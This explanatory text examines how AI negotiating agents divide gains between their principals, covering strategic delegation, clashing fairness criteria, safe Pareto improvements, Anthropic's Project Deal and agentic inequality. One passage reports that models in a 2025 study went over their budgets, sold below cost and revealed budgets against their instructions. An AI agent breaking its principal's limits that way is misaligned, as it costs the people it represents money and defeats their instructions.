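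Measuring gains against each person's alternatives has some merit. At $65, the buyer with a second bike on offer gains only $10 from the deal, while the seller gains $30. But people's alternatives often depend on wealth and luck. Someone who is behind on the rent can't wait for a better offer the way someone with savings can. If each deal starts from those alternatives, the richer person tends to get more out of it and enters the next deal in a stronger position.

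Counting alternatives also gives people a reason to give up points to secure ones they will never use. If Ana gives up 3 points to line up the small studio, she gets T instead of N and still ends up with 11 points instead of 10. Ben loses 3 points, and their total falls from 14 to 12.

The no-deal outcome can also include a threat. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben has an alternative, but Ana announces that if the deal fails, she will take over the lease on the garage where Ben works. She would lose 1 point and he would lose 8. With a no-deal outcome of (−1, −8), the products are 135 for T, 132 for N and 98 for E. T wins, even though Ana never carries out the threat and would be worse off if she did.

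One alternative is equal division, which uses outside options only to rule out plans that someone would reject. It selects E when nobody has an outside option and when Ben has one worth 3. If Ana can get 9 elsewhere, it selects N, the more equal of the two plans she would accept. This protects Ben, but it gives Ana little credit for what she could have gotten without him.

Another approach is to measure gains from what each person would have if the other left them alone. This baseline counts the small studio and excludes the threat to the garage, which seems right in both cases. But it is hard to decide what counts as a threat. If the small studio is the last one in town and Ben wants it too, Ana's plan to rent it is an ordinary alternative for her and also a way to hurt him.

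### Sending a tougher agent

A principal with no alternative can get a similar advantage by choosing a stubborn agent. If Ben's agent knows that Ana's agent will accept nothing below 14, it will accept T. Ana does better with the stubborn agent even though it is poorly aligned with her. It treats N as no better than no deal, while she would much rather have N.

Economists call this *strategic delegation*. The article *Strategic delegation* quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that it may be rational to select irrational partners or agents. John Vickers in 1985 and several other economists in 1987 built formal models in which a firm's owner gains by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit, such as sales.

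For example, suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $1 per unit, and the price in dollars is 13 minus the total number of units they make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns $16. Now suppose one owner tells her manager to count each unit sold as worth an extra $3. Her firm then makes 6 units, and the other firm's best reply is to cut back to 3. The table gives the two owners' profits in dollars, with the first owner's listed first.

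| | Second owner rewards profit only | Second owner also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| First owner rewards profit only | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| First owner also rewards sales | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, so both do, and each ends up with $10 instead of $16. But if firms choose prices instead of quantities, owners usually want less aggressive managers, because a rival responds to a high price by raising its own. Delegation then increases both firms' profits.

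In the studio, two tough agents do much worse than two tough managers. Suppose each principal can send either a flexible agent or a firm one that accepts only its principal's favourite plan. Two flexible agents settle on N.

| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is flexible | N: 10, 4 | R: 1, 7 |
| Ana's agent is firm | T: 14, 1 | No deal: 0, 0 |

Each principal wants to send a firm agent if the other sends a flexible one, and a flexible agent if the other sends a firm one. In two equilibria, one side gives way, and each principal prefers the one in which the other does. In a third, both choose at random. Ana sends a firm agent 75% of the time and Ben does so 80% of the time, so both agents are firm and the deal fails 60% of the time. Ana then averages 2.8 points and Ben 1.75, compared with 10 and 4 if both had sent flexible agents.

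Firmness therefore helps a principal only if the other side learns of it in time and believes it. If Ana and Ben both lock in their instructions before either can check the other's, they may discover too late that their agents can't agree. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses advanced AI systems that might verify each other's decision procedures, for instance by reading source code. This ability could make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, but it would also let agents verify cooperative ones.

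### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents can reach the same deadlock when both are trying to be fair. If Ana's agent insists on the highest total, Ben's insists on maximin, and neither will accept the other's standard, Ana and Ben get nothing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes this as a key obstacle to cooperation that can occur even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. In Baumann's example, one side considers the Nash criterion fair and the other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

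The difference between the two rules can be small compared with what each person loses if the agents fail to agree. If N isn't available and Ana and Ben can draw lots, each person's average payoff differs by less than a point between the rules, but without an agreement Ana loses at least 7.8 points and Ben at least 4.33.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when separate developers train agents to follow different criteria. In its simplest game, two agents each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach has the highest total, and Stravinsky is best by maximin. Choosing between the two with a coin toss that both agents can see has the highest Nash product, with average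 payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If the payoffs are instead (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, every impartial criterion can accept the coin toss. Disagreement between reasonable criteria is therefore a problem for asymmetric games, which include most real negotiations.

They also built a more complicated game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. The grid always holds two coins. The agents can collect one only by stepping on it together, and only the agent of the matching colour can collect the other. The total is highest if they always take the shared coin, but that benefits one agent more. A criterion that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin for itself.

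The agents in this experiment learned to cooperate according to a given criterion and to punish a partner that didn't. Stastny and colleagues then paired agents that had trained separately. They scored each pair by both criteria and kept the higher score, where 0 meant a complete failure to cooperate and 1 meant the best possible result by that criterion. Some agents could follow either criterion and switched when they detected that their partner was using the other one.

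| First agent follows | Second agent follows highest total | Second agent penalises inequality | Second agent can follow either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents used different criteria, the score fell to 0.12 in one arrangement but not in the other, where it was 0.92. This is probably because the agents have unequal positions in the game. If the advantaged agent insists on the highest total and the disadvantaged agent expects some compensation, the advantaged agent treats the other's attempts to take it as defection and punishes them. If they swap criteria, each is willing to give more than the other asks for. In the studio, an agent for Ana that favoured E could easily reach a deal with an agent for Ben that favoured T.

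The paper's appendix bounds what agents can get when each insists on the criterion that suits its own principal. Suppose E is a stable agreement, so Ana's agent can't gain by departing from it. If her agent holds out for T while Ben's agent sticks to E, Ana gets at most 6, her payoff under E. The same reasoning applied to T shows that Ben gets at most 1, his payoff under T. Both would do better under N, where Ana gets 10 and Ben gets 4.

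Flexible agents largely avoided the problem. When one agent could follow either criterion, the score in the worst arrangement rose from 0.12 to 0.69. But a flexible agent ends up following whichever criterion its partner insists on if the partner accepts only one. If Ana's agent accepts T or E and Ben's agent accepts only E, they get E. A principal therefore has a reason to send an agent with a narrow view of fairness. Ana's agent, for example, can hold out for 14 if it sincerely accepts only the highest total as fair.

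These agents were small, played simple games, and knew each other's rewards exactly. They also couldn't discuss which criterion to use, and Stastny and colleagues suggest exploring such discussion in future work. Baumann recommends that agents aim for partial cooperation when they can't agree on what is fair, and that they keep punishments proportionate instead of permanently refusing to cooperate. This would help Ana and Ben, provided their agents can recognise an honest disagreement.

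### Safe Pareto improvements

Ana and Ben could try to prevent a deadlock by giving their agents binding instructions in advance, but such instructions can support any of the four plans. Moshe Tennenholtz proved that programs that can read each other can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least their *threat point*, the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Either agent can refuse a deal, so both threat points in the studio are 0, and every plan qualifies. To choose one, Ana and Ben would have to agree on what counts as an improvement. If Ana expects her agent to get T and Ben expects his to get R, neither will see N as an improvement.

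In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that avoid this argument. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as under the original delegation, whatever the agents would have done, so the principals don't need to estimate how likely each outcome was.

Their example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert with an army or refrain:

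| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both representatives make a demand, the countries go to war, which is worth −3 to each. To avoid this, the countries tell their representatives to raise no army, but to choose as if two demands were still worth −3 to each country. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, they now have an unarmed dispute, which is actually worth 1 to each country. The values of all other outcomes stay the same.

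This assumes that representatives never choose an action when another would be better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instructions must also take effect only if the other country adopts matching ones, because a country that disarmed alone could be invaded. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) extends the approach to promises that the parties can check afterwards.

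Ana and Ben can apply the same idea to the studio by agreeing on a fallback plan that takes effect if both agents are firm and the deal fails. The agents must still act as if failure were worth nothing. Otherwise, a fallback of T would give Ana's agent a strong incentive to make the talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a similar method called renegotiation, in which programs replace an inefficient result with one that is better for both sides.

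Any of the four plans is a safe fallback, because each gives Ana and Ben more than nothing. But the choice has a large effect on how they share the improvement. These are their average payoffs if the talks would have failed 60% of the time, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random:

| Fallback | Ana's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| T | 11.2 | 2.35 |
| N | 8.8 | 4.15 |
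| E | 6.4 | 5.35 |
| R | 3.4 | 5.95 |

With T as the fallback, the improvement adds 9 points in total, and Ben gets 0.6 of them. Like every other row with a fallback, this is a safe Pareto improvement. That guarantees that neither principal is harmed, but it doesn't determine who benefits, so Ana and Ben still need a fairness criterion to choose between the rows.

A safe improvement also can't correct an unfair result that is already Pareto-optimal. If Ana's agent is firm and Ben's is flexible, they get T, and any change that helped Ben would leave Ana worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the representatives reach (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Giving both players 3 for certain would be better for each on average, but it isn't safe, because whoever would have got 4 loses a point.

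They acknowledge that principals may disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. In one variant, Aliceland gets the desert peacefully if both sides demand it, and Bobbesia prefers the original proposal. They suggest that a principal can accept whatever safe improvement the others want, as long as nobody can safely improve it further. This is good advice for avoiding a war, and Ben would gain from following it. But if Ana knows he will follow it, she has no reason to propose any fallback except T.

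Sometimes only one side can gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allow players to make payments to each other. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst outcome is that both dare:

| What the players would have done | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the improvement |
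|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only player 1 dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

For example, if player 2 would have dared and player 1 would not, they switch to the outcome worth (6, 1), and player 1 transfers four points to player 2. Player 2 never gains or loses from the scheme. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that no other scheme of this type would give either player more in any of the four outcomes.

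They also tested several kinds of safe improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size. Allowing payments made safe improvements more common and increased the average total gain. But it also tended to make the players less able to agree on which improvement to use, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

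## What happens when principals have agents of unequal ability

So far, Ana's and Ben's agents have differed in firmness but not in negotiating skill. In practice, one principal may have a stronger model than the other. Anthropic tested the effect of this in Project Deal, the office market where the folding bike sold for $65.

In December 2025, the company ran four copies of the market in parallel for the same 69 employees, who had $100 each to spend. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged real goods based on the deals in one all-Opus market. The agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about 5.4 per person counting both purchases and sales. The employees didn't know which market was real or how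 the markets differed until they had filled in a survey.

Chance decided who got which model in the mixed markets, so comparing Opus users with Haiku users gives a fair estimate of the model's effect:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
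| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, every effect is statistically significant except the one on an item's chance of selling.

For 44 items, a Haiku agent made the sale in one mixed market and an Opus agent in the other. The Opus agents got $3.64 more on average, which is a lot in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. For one of these items, a lab-grown ruby, the Opus agent asked $60 and interested buyers bid the price up to $65, while the Haiku agent asked $40 and came down to $35.

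The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals. Anthropic also reports that Opus agents sold to Haiku buyers for an average of $24.18 and to Opus buyers for an average of $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 effect of the buyer's model, but the estimate is the better guide because the two averages don't compare the same items.

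This was a pilot in which volunteers from Anthropic's staff traded with colleagues for small sums. All the agents ran on one developer's models, and Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive. Random assignment makes the direction of the effect convincing, but there is little reason to expect the same dollar amounts elsewhere.

### Why total welfare misses a change in price

The bike was one of the items that sold for different prices. With the same buyer and seller, an Opus agent sold it for $65 and a Haiku agent for $38. Using the limits assumed earlier, $35 for the seller and $95 for the buyer, the results are:

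| Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for $65 | $30 | $30 | $60 | 50% |
| Sold for $38 | $3 | $57 | $60 | 5% |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |

The weaker agent costs its principal nine tenths of the gain, but the total doesn't change. This holds for any price at which the sale goes through. If the item is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, and the price is p, then

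(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

The price cancels out, so total and average welfare are the same whether the sale happens at $38 or $65. Both fall if the sale is missed, because the whole $60 is lost.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulates an extreme case, in which a hotel seller is programmed to make the most profitable offer that each of 60 simulated buyers would accept. The combined gain of buyers and seller reached 100% of the highest possible total, but the buyers gained nothing. Zhu and Chang then added two platform rules, which stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and from forcing optional extras into the package. Buyers gained 44 points on average and sellers lost 68.5, so the total fell by 24.5. Whether the rules count as a success therefore depends on whether they are judged by the total or by the buyers' gains.

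*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulates sellers of identical goods in a market where the total gain is 260 per period at any price. Consumers got between none and 96% of that gain, depending on which agents competed. In a second market, where the sellers' goods differed, prices did affect the total, as they do whenever a high price stops someone from buying something worth more to them than it costs to supply.

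In the studio, where Ana and Ben can't pay each other, judging the effects of unequal ability by the total payoff is misleading, because a stronger agent looks good for the group when it works for Ana and bad when it works for Ben. If Ana's agent is strong enough to get T instead of N, the total rises from 14 to 15, but Ben's payoff falls from 4 to 1. If Ben's agent is strong enough to get E, the total falls to 12.

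It isn't clear how much the missed deals in Project Deal reduced the total value of the deals made. Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users, but an Opus agent may have bought something that another agent would otherwise have bought. To measure the loss, one would have to compare the total value of deals in the mixed markets with the total in the all-Opus markets.

The total can also fall because principals pay for stronger agents whose extra ability only changes the price. Suppose Opus costs $1 more per deal than Haiku and the two price effects are additive. The table shows each side's gain or loss in dollars, seller first, compared with both using Haiku.

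| | Buyer uses Haiku | Buyer uses Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Haiku | 0, 0 | −2.45, +1.45 |
| Seller uses Opus | +1.68, −2.68 | −0.77, −1.23 |

Each side does better with Opus whatever the other side uses, so both pay for it. The price is then only 23 cents higher than if both had used Haiku, and both sides are worse off after paying the fee. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two firms that rewarded their managers for sales. The example leaves out the extra deals that stronger agents find, which could justify the fee.

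### Why the losing side may not notice

A seller who would have taken $35 for the bike and gets $38 has no obvious reason to complain, because the sale is better than keeping the bike and the agent followed its instructions. To learn that the gain could have been $30 instead of $3, the seller would have to know what a stronger agent would have got from the same buyer. If the agent misses a sale, the seller may conclude that nobody wanted the bike.

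Keeping records wouldn't help much. The price effects in Project Deal add up to about $14 per person over an average of 5.4 deals, spread across items as different as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic measured those effects using 782 deals and comparing sales of the same items in more than one market.

Participants had an unusually good chance to notice any difference between the agents, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly, but not significantly, higher for Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their overall results higher in the Opus market and 11 in the Haiku market.

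Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The 17 to 11 split is in the direction one would expect if people did notice, and with only 28 people, it would have taken 20 on one side to reach significance. The fairness averages may also hide a difference between the models. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent's advantages in selling and buying would move the average in opposite directions.

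The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results were not necessarily mistaken. They were ranking everything they had bought and sold, and someone might reasonably care more about getting a book they really wanted than about saving $2.45 on a book they didn't really want.

### Larger gaps and expensive mistakes

An earlier experiment tested models from more developers on much more expensive goods. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products at five buyer budgets, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The researchers instructed buyers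 to refuse any price above their budget and sellers to refuse any price below their cost.

To measure the effect of a mismatch, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak. They looked at 39 cases in which all the pairings reached a deal, and used the price that two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on as the baseline:

| Weak model | Price it paid to a strong seller | Price it got from a strong buyer |
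|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

Using a weak model hurt sellers much more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages are changes in price, and profit falls by a larger percentage. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. However, the average price in these cases was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mainly reflect the property deals.

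OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer sales than average. GPT-4.1 balanced price and number of sales better and earned the highest total profit, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5.

Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget 12% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 8% of the time as a seller. For GPT-3.5, both figures were around 6%. Other buyers paid more than the retail price when they had money to spare, often after the seller asked about their budget and they revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Buyers with generous budgets also settled sooner. Discounts were almost nine percentage points larger at the most favourable budget level than at the least favourable one. Some weak buyers instead kept haggling until they ran out of rounds, even after the seller had named a final price.

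These mistakes affect the buyer and seller's combined gain differently. When a buyer pays more than the retail price, the extra money goes to the seller and the total stays the same. But suppose an item costs the seller $100 and is worth only $80 to the buyer, which is the buyer's whole budget. Any sale then loses them $20 in total, and the price only determines who bears the loss.

All of these models are now well behind the frontier. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between mostly newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a supplier had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the developers' flagship models.

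The gap in bargaining strength lasted longer than the blunders did. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 52.3% of the gain. When the two swapped roles, the buyer's share was about 17 percentage points lower, at 35.2%. GPT-5.2 was better at holding out, and as a seller it took about 0.4 more rounds to agree. The mismatch had little effect on the total gain. Before accounting for losses from delay, mismatched pairs captured 96.8% of the available gain and matched pairs 96.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

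### A better model or better instructions

Liang and Xu's results also qualify those of Project Deal. Within OpenAI's family, the more capable model took more of the gain whether buying or selling, but this pattern didn't hold across developers. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, is capable but kept only 27% of the gain when selling to the other two flagships. A principal who pays for a model with a higher general ranking may not get a better negotiator.

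The principals' instructions about delay affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. In each negotiation, the instructions gave both agents the two sides' discount factors, which set how much of each side's payoff remained after another round of talks. Across the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the gain when the seller was the impatient side and about 26% when the buyer was. A principal can tell an agent to be patient at no expense, regardless of how much delay would actually reduce the principal's payoff.

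Instructions seemed to matter much less in Project Deal. Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, but these agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item and did not pay less when buying. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices those employees had set.

The two results are compatible because telling an agent to "lowball at first" changes its opening offer, while telling it that delay does little harm changes which offers are worth accepting. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for toughness may have differed from the rest in other ways.

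People differ in their skill at writing instructions for agents. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write a strategy for an agent negotiating over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get the same car elsewhere for $22,000, so every deal divided a surplus of $4,000. Each person wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on the results. The bonus gave everyone the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the outcome.

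The results still varied at least as much as when people haggled directly. The principals' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. Using a better model made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality. If so, giving Ana and Ben the same model would not be enough to give them equally strong agents.

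### Agentic inequality

Over many deals, small disadvantages matter most if the same people always have them. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that this may happen, and they distinguish three ways access to agents can be unequal.

*Availability* is whether someone can use an agent at all. A service may exist but be too expensive, too hard to use, or not offered in the person's language. *Quality* covers reasoning ability, speed, reliability and disposition, as well as access to tools and data. An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service.

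*Quantity* is how many agents someone can run at once. Having more agents could help in bargaining by providing more outside options. A buyer with twenty agents can approach twenty sellers, and a good second offer lowers the price, as it did in the bike sale. Several cheap agents can sometimes make up for not having a good one, but the benefit shrinks quickly if they all work in the same way.

Earlier technologies also spread unevenly, but Sharp and colleagues think agents are different because one person can delegate to many of them and because they compete directly with one another. For example, a neighbour with a better agent may get the bike you wanted, or charge you more for one they are selling, whereas a neighbour's better spreadsheet doesn't make yours worse.

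A cheap tier of "good-enough" agents is less likely to cover most needs when those needs include bargaining. An agent that can fill in a benefits form is still good enough when richer people have better ones. But when two agents bargain over a fixed gain, the outcome depends on their relative ability, so an agent that was good enough last year may not be this year if other agents have improved.

The argument that inequality will compound is that developers charge more for models that reason better, so richer people get stronger agents. Those agents get better deals, which make their principals richer and able to afford the next model. Large firms also have private data that can improve their agents, and they collect more data as they gain customers. Project Deal supports the claim that stronger agents get better deals. But its random assignment removed the link between wealth and agent quality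 by design, so it can't show whether the whole cycle operates. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are largely unmeasured and suggest tracking agent use by income and the gap between free and paid agents.

It is also unclear how much of this inequality would be unfair. Sharp and colleagues point out that societies already tolerate large differences in who can afford a good lawyer or financial adviser. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents should be judged more strictly because agents can act at much greater scale.

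### What cheap agents do for poor bargainers

Comparing Haiku users with Opus users leaves out how people would do without an agent. Suppose the bike is worth $95 to a timid buyer, who would pay $90 haggling alone, $75 with a cheap agent, and $55 with the best agent. The cheap agent raises the buyer's gain from $5 to $20, which is half of what a richer buyer would gain with the best agent. The same sale can therefore support both the worry about inequality and the case for cheap agents.

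There is some evidence that agents can outperform people who bargain for themselves. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an elite business school negotiated against GPT-5 after taking a negotiation course. GPT-5 did as well as the students or better. Most people have had no such training, so they might have more to gain from an agent. *PieArena* also tested software that makes an agent track what the other side wants and plan each round. It helped weaker models most. In negotiations over several issues, it moved Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 from 12th to 7th among 13 models. Good software around a cheap model may therefore close part of the gap with stronger models.

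How much an assistant helps its user also depends on how sellers respond. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which half of the customers received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on. If sellers didn't react, the assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day. When sellers could adjust, they raised the daily rate and cut their fees, and the users kept $8.70. Lower bills accounted for $5.00 of this, which was largely a transfer from the sellers. The other $3.70 came from getting a car, because some customers without an assistant never finished booking and had to take taxis. Completing those bookings also raised the combined gains of customers and sellers.

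Economic theory suggests that if customers with assistants avoid fees, sellers may raise the basic price for everyone, so people without assistants could pay for other people's savings. Huang and Xiao's earlier, simpler model predicted an extra cost of $3.60 a day for unassisted customers. In their full simulation, the extra cost was $0.38 a day, and it could easily have been zero. They found that the result depends on how sellers set their fees. The result may not carry over to human customers, because the simulated customers read the fine print on more than 80% of days, while at most 1% of real shoppers read it.

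People also have to be willing to let an agent bargain for them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations. Participants preferred help they could override, although the delegate got better results. The experimenters had not told them how well it performed, which may explain some of their reluctance.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the early evidence that people with weaker agents lose out, but questions whether this is worse than the inequalities that already exist. Online platforms have a lot of power over their users, and agents that work for the users could reduce it. That would help both Ana and Ben when they deal with a platform, but it wouldn't help Ben when he deals with Ana and her agent is stronger.

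## How language-model agents divide gains when they negotiate

In Project Deal, people with the stronger model got better prices. Giving both sides the same model removes that advantage, but one principal may still get most of the gain, and the agents may miss gains that both principals could have had.

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems with AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over online purchases, taxi rides, food deliveries and apartment rentals. In each negotiation, the same model played every buyer and seller. The agents had to agree on a price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. Each agent knew what the terms were worth to its own side but not to the other.

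Unlike the price, these other terms can change the total gain. Suppose a one-year lease costs a tenant $100 in lost flexibility but is worth $300 to the landlord. Signing for a year adds $200 to their total gain, and the rent determines how they split it. Agents that haggle only over the rent will miss the $200.

### Efficient and even deals are rare

To compare deals, Liu and colleagues divide each side's gain by the highest total gain available in that negotiation. They call a deal efficient if the two fractions add up to within 0.05 of 1. They also call it fair if it is efficient and the product of the fractions is at least 0.20. When the fractions add up to exactly 1, this test allows any split from 50:50 to about 72:28.

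Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the efficient range in 21.2% of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Only 8.5% of Claude's agreements and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fair, and none of the five models exceeded 8.9%. Each model made at most about 14 such deals, so the percentages show that these deals are rare but are a poor basis for ranking the models.

The next table covers all 160 negotiations and gives gains as fractions of the highest possible total. A negotiation counts as zero if the agents failed to agree or if the contract left either side worse off than no deal.

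| Model | Ran out of rounds | Total gain | Worse-off side's gain | Worse-off side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.148 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 0.119 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 0.43 | 0.126 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 0.35 | 0.083 | 24% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.085 | 29% |

The worse-off side's share is close to the 28.6% that Ben gets under plan N, so the typical division was uneven but not extreme. The low totals hurt the worse-off side at least as much as the uneven division did. With Gemini's agents, that side would have gained 0.27 either from an equal split of the total they reached or from the highest total divided in the same proportions as before. For the other four models, reaching the highest total would have helped the worse-off side more than splitting the actual total equally.

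The models also made fewer worthwhile deals than their low timeout rates suggest. The contracts InternVL3-38B's agents agreed on averaged 57% of the highest total, but its average across all negotiations was 29%. Timeouts were too rare to explain this gap, so one side seems to have often accepted a contract that was worse for it than no deal. Gemini had almost no timeouts, but its average also fell, from 67% to 54%, when all negotiations were counted. An agent could easily accept such a contract by getting a good price and overlooking how the other terms hurt its principal.

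AgenticPay's main score combines inefficiency and unevenness. With r_b and r_s as the buyer's and seller's fractions, a deal in the first round scores

20 + 320 × r_b × r_s

out of 100, and each further round takes off about 1%. A 90:10 split of the highest total scores 48.8, and so does an equal split of only 60% of it. Gemini had the best average, 42.3, but the score alone doesn't reveal which problem held it back.

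Buyers and sellers also fared differently when both sides used the same model. On measures of each side's own gain, Gemini did better as a buyer (45.6) than as a seller (37.8), while Qwen did better as a seller (30.8) than as a buyer (23.1). Both models faced the same tasks, so the difference probably comes from how each model performs in each role. A principal could be at a disadvantage even when the other side's agent is identical.

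### Equal goods can have unequal value

Agents can propose an equal split of goods without knowing what the other side wants. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies a game in which an equal split is often a mistake. Two agents share a supply of three materials, such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent earns points by completing projects that need particular amounts of these materials, and neither can see the other's projects. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both submit their orders at the same time. If their combined order for any material exceeds the supply, both score zero.

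Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, in every pairing. Both agents took the same amount of a shared material in 12.5% of rounds, but in 48.8% of those rounds their combined score was below the best possible. Yao and colleagues call an equal split with a lower combined score than possible "perfunctory fairness". It was most common for Claude, at 7.3% of rounds, and least common for GPT-5 mini, at 4.7%.

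One of their scenarios shows what can go wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben are the principals and have 10 units of stone to share. Each has a project that turns 3 units into 9 points and can repeat it. Ben can also turn 2 units into 4 points. (His 9-point project needs a little wood as well, but there is plenty.) These are some of the possible divisions:

| Stone for Ana | Stone for Ben | Ana's points | Ben's points | Total |
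|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 9 | 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 29 |

The 2 points in the last two rows come from minor projects that don't use stone.

Halving the stone gives Ben 4 points more than Ana because she has no use for her last two units. The equal split also isn't Pareto-optimal. If Ana gives Ben one of those units, he can complete his 9-point project twice and score 18, while she still scores 9.

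However, the division with the highest total, 29, is not a fair alternative, because it leaves one person with 2 points. Yao and colleagues count a round as optimal only if it reaches that total. By maximin, the equal split of stone is better, since both people get at least 9. The two divisions worth 27 also guarantee 9 each, and they have the highest Nash product. A round that the study counts as suboptimal can therefore be fairer than the optimal one.

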